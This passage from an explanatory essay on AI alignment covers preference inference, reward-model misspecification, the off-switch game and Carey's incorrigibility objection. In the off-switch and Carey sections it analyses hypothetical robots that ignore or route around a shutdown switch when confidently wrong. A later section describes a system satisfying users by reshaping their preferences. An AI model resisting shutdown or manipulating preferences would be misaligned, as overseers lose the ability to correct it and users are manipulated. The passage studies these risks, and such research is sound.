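Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B 73 per cent of the time. The gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. Setting β to 2 would halve the gap, but that only changes the unit of measurement.

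Now suppose the rater clicks at random half the time because she is bored. Out of 100 comparisons, 50 are random and give A about 25 wins. The other 48 wins must come from the 50 comparisons she read, so she picks A 96 per cent of the time when she pays attention. The gap is then ln(0.96 / 0.04), or about 3.2.

Either way, A is better than B. The mistake becomes harmful when the system has to compare gaps. Let A be a correct answer, B an answer with a small mistake and C a piece of dangerous advice, which the rater considers worse than A by 10. When she is attentive she practically never picks C, but her random clicks still give it a quarter of its comparisons with A. The Boltzmann rule turns 75 per cent into a gap of only 1.1. If she has compared A with B and A with C, but never B with C, the reward model learns these scores:

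| Answer | Utility to the rater | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| B (small mistake) | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| C (dangerous) | −10 | −1.1 |
| Even chance of A or C | −5 | −0.55 |

A chatbot that maximises the learned score would choose a gamble that risks C over a certain B, while the rater would prefer B. Collecting more clicks of the same kind would not correct the scores. But the developers might notice that no answer is ever chosen in more than 75 per cent of its comparisons, and change the model to allow for random clicks. The data can therefore reveal the faulty idealisation in this case, though not in others.

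### Values and biases that behaviour cannot separate

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Suppose the cyclist takes the quiet road to work every morning. At least three descriptions fit:

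- She likes quiet, and takes the road she likes best.
- She likes traffic, and always takes the road she likes least.
- She likes nothing in particular, and follows a fixed habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for every reward function there is a planner that would produce the observed behaviour. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help identify her reward function.

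The natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, much as AIXI does for its environments. By this measure, the description of the cyclist as a lover of traffic who always chooses badly is about as simple as the one of a lover of quiet who chooses well, because reversing two signs turns one into the other. The description of a creature of habit is also simple, because it contains little beyond what every adequate description needs to reproduce the cyclist's behaviour.

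A realistic description would be much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a preference for simplicity favours the absurd descriptions over the realistic one. Their argument is mostly qualitative, and all their results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language. But the reversal of signs is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because a machine that cannot distinguish what someone wants from the opposite cannot safely help her.

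Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about a person's rewards or planner that observation cannot supply. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. A system could ask the cyclist what she likes, but it would then have to assume that she usually tells the truth and knows what she likes. Resource-rational analysis might supply assumptions about the planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that applying it here seems extremely difficult and requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

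The Allais choices show how hard it can be to settle on such assumptions. Suppose a machine observes someone prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble that might pay five million, and then prefer the riskier of the two remaining lotteries. If she ought to satisfy independence, one of her choices was a mistake that the machine should not copy. If she values certainty in itself, both choices show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The machine's designer must therefore take a position on a question on which Gustafsson and Buchak disagree, or make the machine uncertain about it.

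### How much error a model can tolerate

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much an error in the model distorts what the system learns. Skalse and Abate studied this question mathematically for a learner with unlimited data. They asked when the inferred reward function would have the same optimal policies (rules for what to do in each situation) as the true one, and when it would meet the stricter condition of ranking all policies in the same order.

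| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Tolerates no error | Not guaranteed even without error |
| Boltzmann | Tolerates any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and every action has some chance | Tolerates only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Tolerates some errors, which are hard to describe simply | Tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness |

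The bored rater satisfies the condition in the middle of the table. She still picks the best answer most often, so the reward model puts A first, although it misranks the gamble between A and C.

None of the three models is robust to errors about how actions lead to results, or about the person's *discount factor*, the rate at which she values later rewards less than earlier ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a ranking of policies that is more than slightly wrong, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies alike, 0.5 means that their rankings are nearly unrelated, and 1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. However small the error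 in the discount factor, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

For example, suppose a machine assumes that a woman values a reward next year at 99 per cent of the same reward today. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour, and add a bonus of 99,000 for starting a certain job and a penalty of 100,000 for leaving it a year later. Under the machine's assumption, the penalty counts as 99,000 when she decides whether to start, so the two cancel and the new reward function fits her behaviour as well as the old one. But if her true discount factor is 98 per cent, the penalty counts as only 98,000, and the additions make the job look 1,000 better than it is. The bonus and penalty can be scaled up until this difference outweighs everything she cares about, so a machine that learned the new reward function and then planned with her true discount factor might push her into a job she never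 wanted.

Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the record of someone's behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking almost completely. Such errors may do little harm when the preferences involved are weak. A person who picks A over B 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost exactly like one who picks A 49.9 per cent of the time. On the Boltzmann model, they rank A and B in opposite orders, but neither cares much which they get. The distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts mistaking one person's ranking for the other's as a complete reversal.

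Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too begin with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, they can take any set of recorded actions and construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, and they think real biases are unlikely to work that way.

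They therefore add an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely does not become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will not lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best. They then prove that

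expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between behaviour and model

where c is a positive number that measures how strongly log-concave the behaviour is. The divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Halving it halves the largest error that the theorem allows.

The guarantee can be very weak, however. For someone whose discount factor γ* differs from the assumed factor γ, Hong and colleagues prove that

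divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the right-hand side of the formula is about 9. But if we modelled the person as having no aims and choosing among the five actions at random, the divergence would never exceed ln 5, or about 1.6. So in this example, the formula gives a weaker guarantee than the random model.

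Their experiments are better evidence for optimism. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person tried to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava, and could stop on the way for a smaller reward. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was from the flights of pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

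Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing a version of the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models that ranged from a nearly perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

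These tests favoured the learner, since it had to infer only one number and each new model of the players moved directly towards the correct model. Researchers who improve a model of human behaviour usually correct one bias at a time. Correcting one error can make the remaining errors do more harm, as with the gambler who doubled probabilities and halved prizes. The theorem does not rule this out, because it shows that an upper bound on the error falls, not that the error itself falls at each step.

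Skalse and Abate criticise the theorem for other reasons. In most real problems, more than one reward function fits the data best, and Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues also measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be misleading because, if every reward is tiny, a reward function is close to its exact opposite by this measure.

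The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case among all possible reward functions, while Hong and colleagues consider average errors when the learner already has nearly complete information about the reward. A machine given a pilot's goal of landing on the pad does not need to consider elaborate bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may help, but note that the remaining ones must include the true one. This is much easier to ensure for a landing game than for someone's career.

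*Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compares the harm done by biases with the harm done by ignoring them. In simulations with random environments and with a car, assuming the Boltzmann rule did much more harm than the biases did when the learner knew about them. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead moves towards a reward at the bottom of a grid because she cannot see the one at the top. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the top reward can't be much better, which someone who knows about her short sight would not conclude. Designers who are unsure which bias a person has could use robustness analysis, by letting the system act only on conclusions that hold under several models of that person.

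### The off-switch game

If a machine can be wrong about what people want, it seems sensible for it to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to do so. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

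| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a judge with error rate e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad for her. She stops the robot exactly when the action would be bad for her, so her decision gives the robot free information, which cannot lower an ideal agent's expected utility. The police report about the gang of bicycle thieves was worth having for the same reason.

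If the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is better than acting only when 6 − 10e is greater than 2, which means that e must be below 0.4. At e = 0.5 her decision contains no information, and being switched off by her is like being struck by lightning. More generally, if the robot thinks that the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. It should therefore defer only if

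e < 1 − p

A robot should defer to a person only if the person is less likely to misjudge the action than the robot is to be wrong in thinking it good. If the robot is 95 per cent sure, the person must err less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the right destination and the child is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

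They do not use a fixed error rate. In their model of an imperfect person, she lets the robot act with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where U is the value of the action to her. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options again, except that β now divides the utility, so that a larger β means more mistakes. Her error rate depends on the stakes. With U = ±10 and β = 10, she errs about 27 per cent of the time, and the robot expects 3.3 from deferring. It stops deferring when β exceeds about 25. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that mistakes follow this formula, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the person's errors.

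Designers cannot make a robot safe simply by making it more uncertain. A robot that rates every action as equally likely to be good or bad would ask permission for everything and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduced the robot's value to the person, and reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) later relaxed another idealisation of the game by giving the person and the robot private information. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether its code works only on 1.0 or only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, for a loss of 5. To complete the example, suppose that running compatible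 code gains 3 and running 1.0 code on version 2.0 loses 1.

If the robot always asks before running code, a woman with version 1.0 should refuse, because she has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5. A woman with version 2.0 should agree, and the average payoff across the two versions is 0.5. If the robot instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the woman knows what a request means and can answer it correctly, which raises the average to 1.25. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy in this example, even though the robot and the woman are both rational and want the same thing.

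Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who sends a machine a message about her preferences, and consider several kinds of bounded rationality. They confirm that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. They also examine cases where sending a message lowers her utility and cases where she cannot compare some options. A person who cannot compare the machine's action with stopping may let it go ahead without thinking the action is better, so a machine that assumes her preferences are complete would infer too much from her permission.

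### Carey's objection

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot's willingness to defer depends on its beliefs being correct. Suppose the robot in the table is 99 per cent sure that the action is good when it should be only 60 per cent sure, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts at once because the person's 10 per cent error rate is higher than the 1 per cent chance it gives to the action being bad. It achieves 2 on average, whereas deferring would have achieved 5. The robot therefore sees no reason to respect the off switch when it is confidently wrong, which is when people need the switch most.

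In Carey's own example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign for the minus. A robot with this fault thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the person orders. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other 95 per cent, the average outcome is

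0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05

An off switch that the robot may ignore makes no difference, because a faulty robot calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and 0 for stopping. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but treats the formula containing θ as certain.

If the programmers instead build the robot to always obey an order to stop, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does anything else. She then gets 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the robot may take a route that avoids the switch if it can find one. Programmers could make the robot indifferent by giving it as much reward for stopping as it would expect from continuing. But, as with the coin-collecting robot, a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch would remove the indifference. Carey would therefore like shutdown to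 depend on one small part of the program that engineers can check, and not on all the robot's beliefs being right.

Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot could also test its model of the person by following her orders for a while and checking whether the model predicts them. This test could catch the wrong sign in Carey's example, because a robot with this fault would expect her to order the risky action but often see her order the safe one. Carey replies that a robot that checks for some errors is still unresponsive to correction when it has others. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this reply, because a model that reverses both the person's wants and her planner predicts every order correctly.

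### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods aim to discover and satisfy a person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, disputes this aim. It opposes the views that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or some aggregate of preferences if it serves many people. Supporters of this approach, such as Stuart Russell, acknowledge that preferences change, can be antisocial and are hard to infer from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that we have to stop treating preferences as basic to deal with such problems.

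One of their objections is that some values may be incommensurable. The graduate who cannot rank medicine and the orchestra shows what this means for the Bradley–Terry rule. Suppose that over many similar decisions she picks each career half the time, and that she picks medicine at £50,500 over medicine at £50,000 in 99 per cent of cases. Under the rule, the odds multiply:

odds(better-paid medicine over orchestra) = odds(better-paid medicine over medicine) × odds(medicine over orchestra) = 99 × 1

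The rule therefore predicts that she will pick the better-paid medical post over the orchestra 99 per cent of the time. If she still picks it only half the time, no scores for the three options can fit her choices. A reward model trained on those choices would have to underestimate how much she prefers a higher salary or assign her a preference between the careers that she does not have.

Another objection is that expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A perfect model of a burglar's preferences gives nobody a reason to help him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. A good accountant already works this way, serving her client's interests but refusing to falsify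 the accounts.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while they interact with a system. It also describes preferences as layered, so someone may want another video now but also want to spend less time watching videos this year. If a system aims only to satisfy expressed preferences, that aim doesn't determine which layer it should favour. The system could also meet its aim by changing what people want. For example, if a viewer likes documentaries but thrillers are easier to supply, a video service could satisfy her perfectly by first teaching her to like thrillers.

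Defenders of preference models can reply that fixed preferences are an idealisation that is adequate for some purposes. A system that recommends a cyclist a route to the station doesn't have time to change what she wants, and the choice involves few incommensurable values. This is a good reply for short, simple tasks, but not for an AI companion that someone talks to every day for years.

They can also add to the model a person's preferences about how her own preferences should change. The viewer may object to the service training her taste, and a better model would count that objection. But her behaviour constrains a reward function less when the function can depend on more things, which worsens the problems found by Armstrong and Mindermann and by Skalse and Abate. Her choices also do not settle whether her wish for another video should take priority over her wish to watch less.

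Finally, defenders can point out that a system guided by social standards faces the same problem of inference, because it has to learn those standards from what people say and do. People who teach it what a good assistant does will sometimes be careless or biased, so it will need a model of their mistakes. This is correct, but people can write down a standard for assistants, argue about it and change it, which they cannot easily do with a normative assumption that a programmer has built into a formula for predicting clicks.
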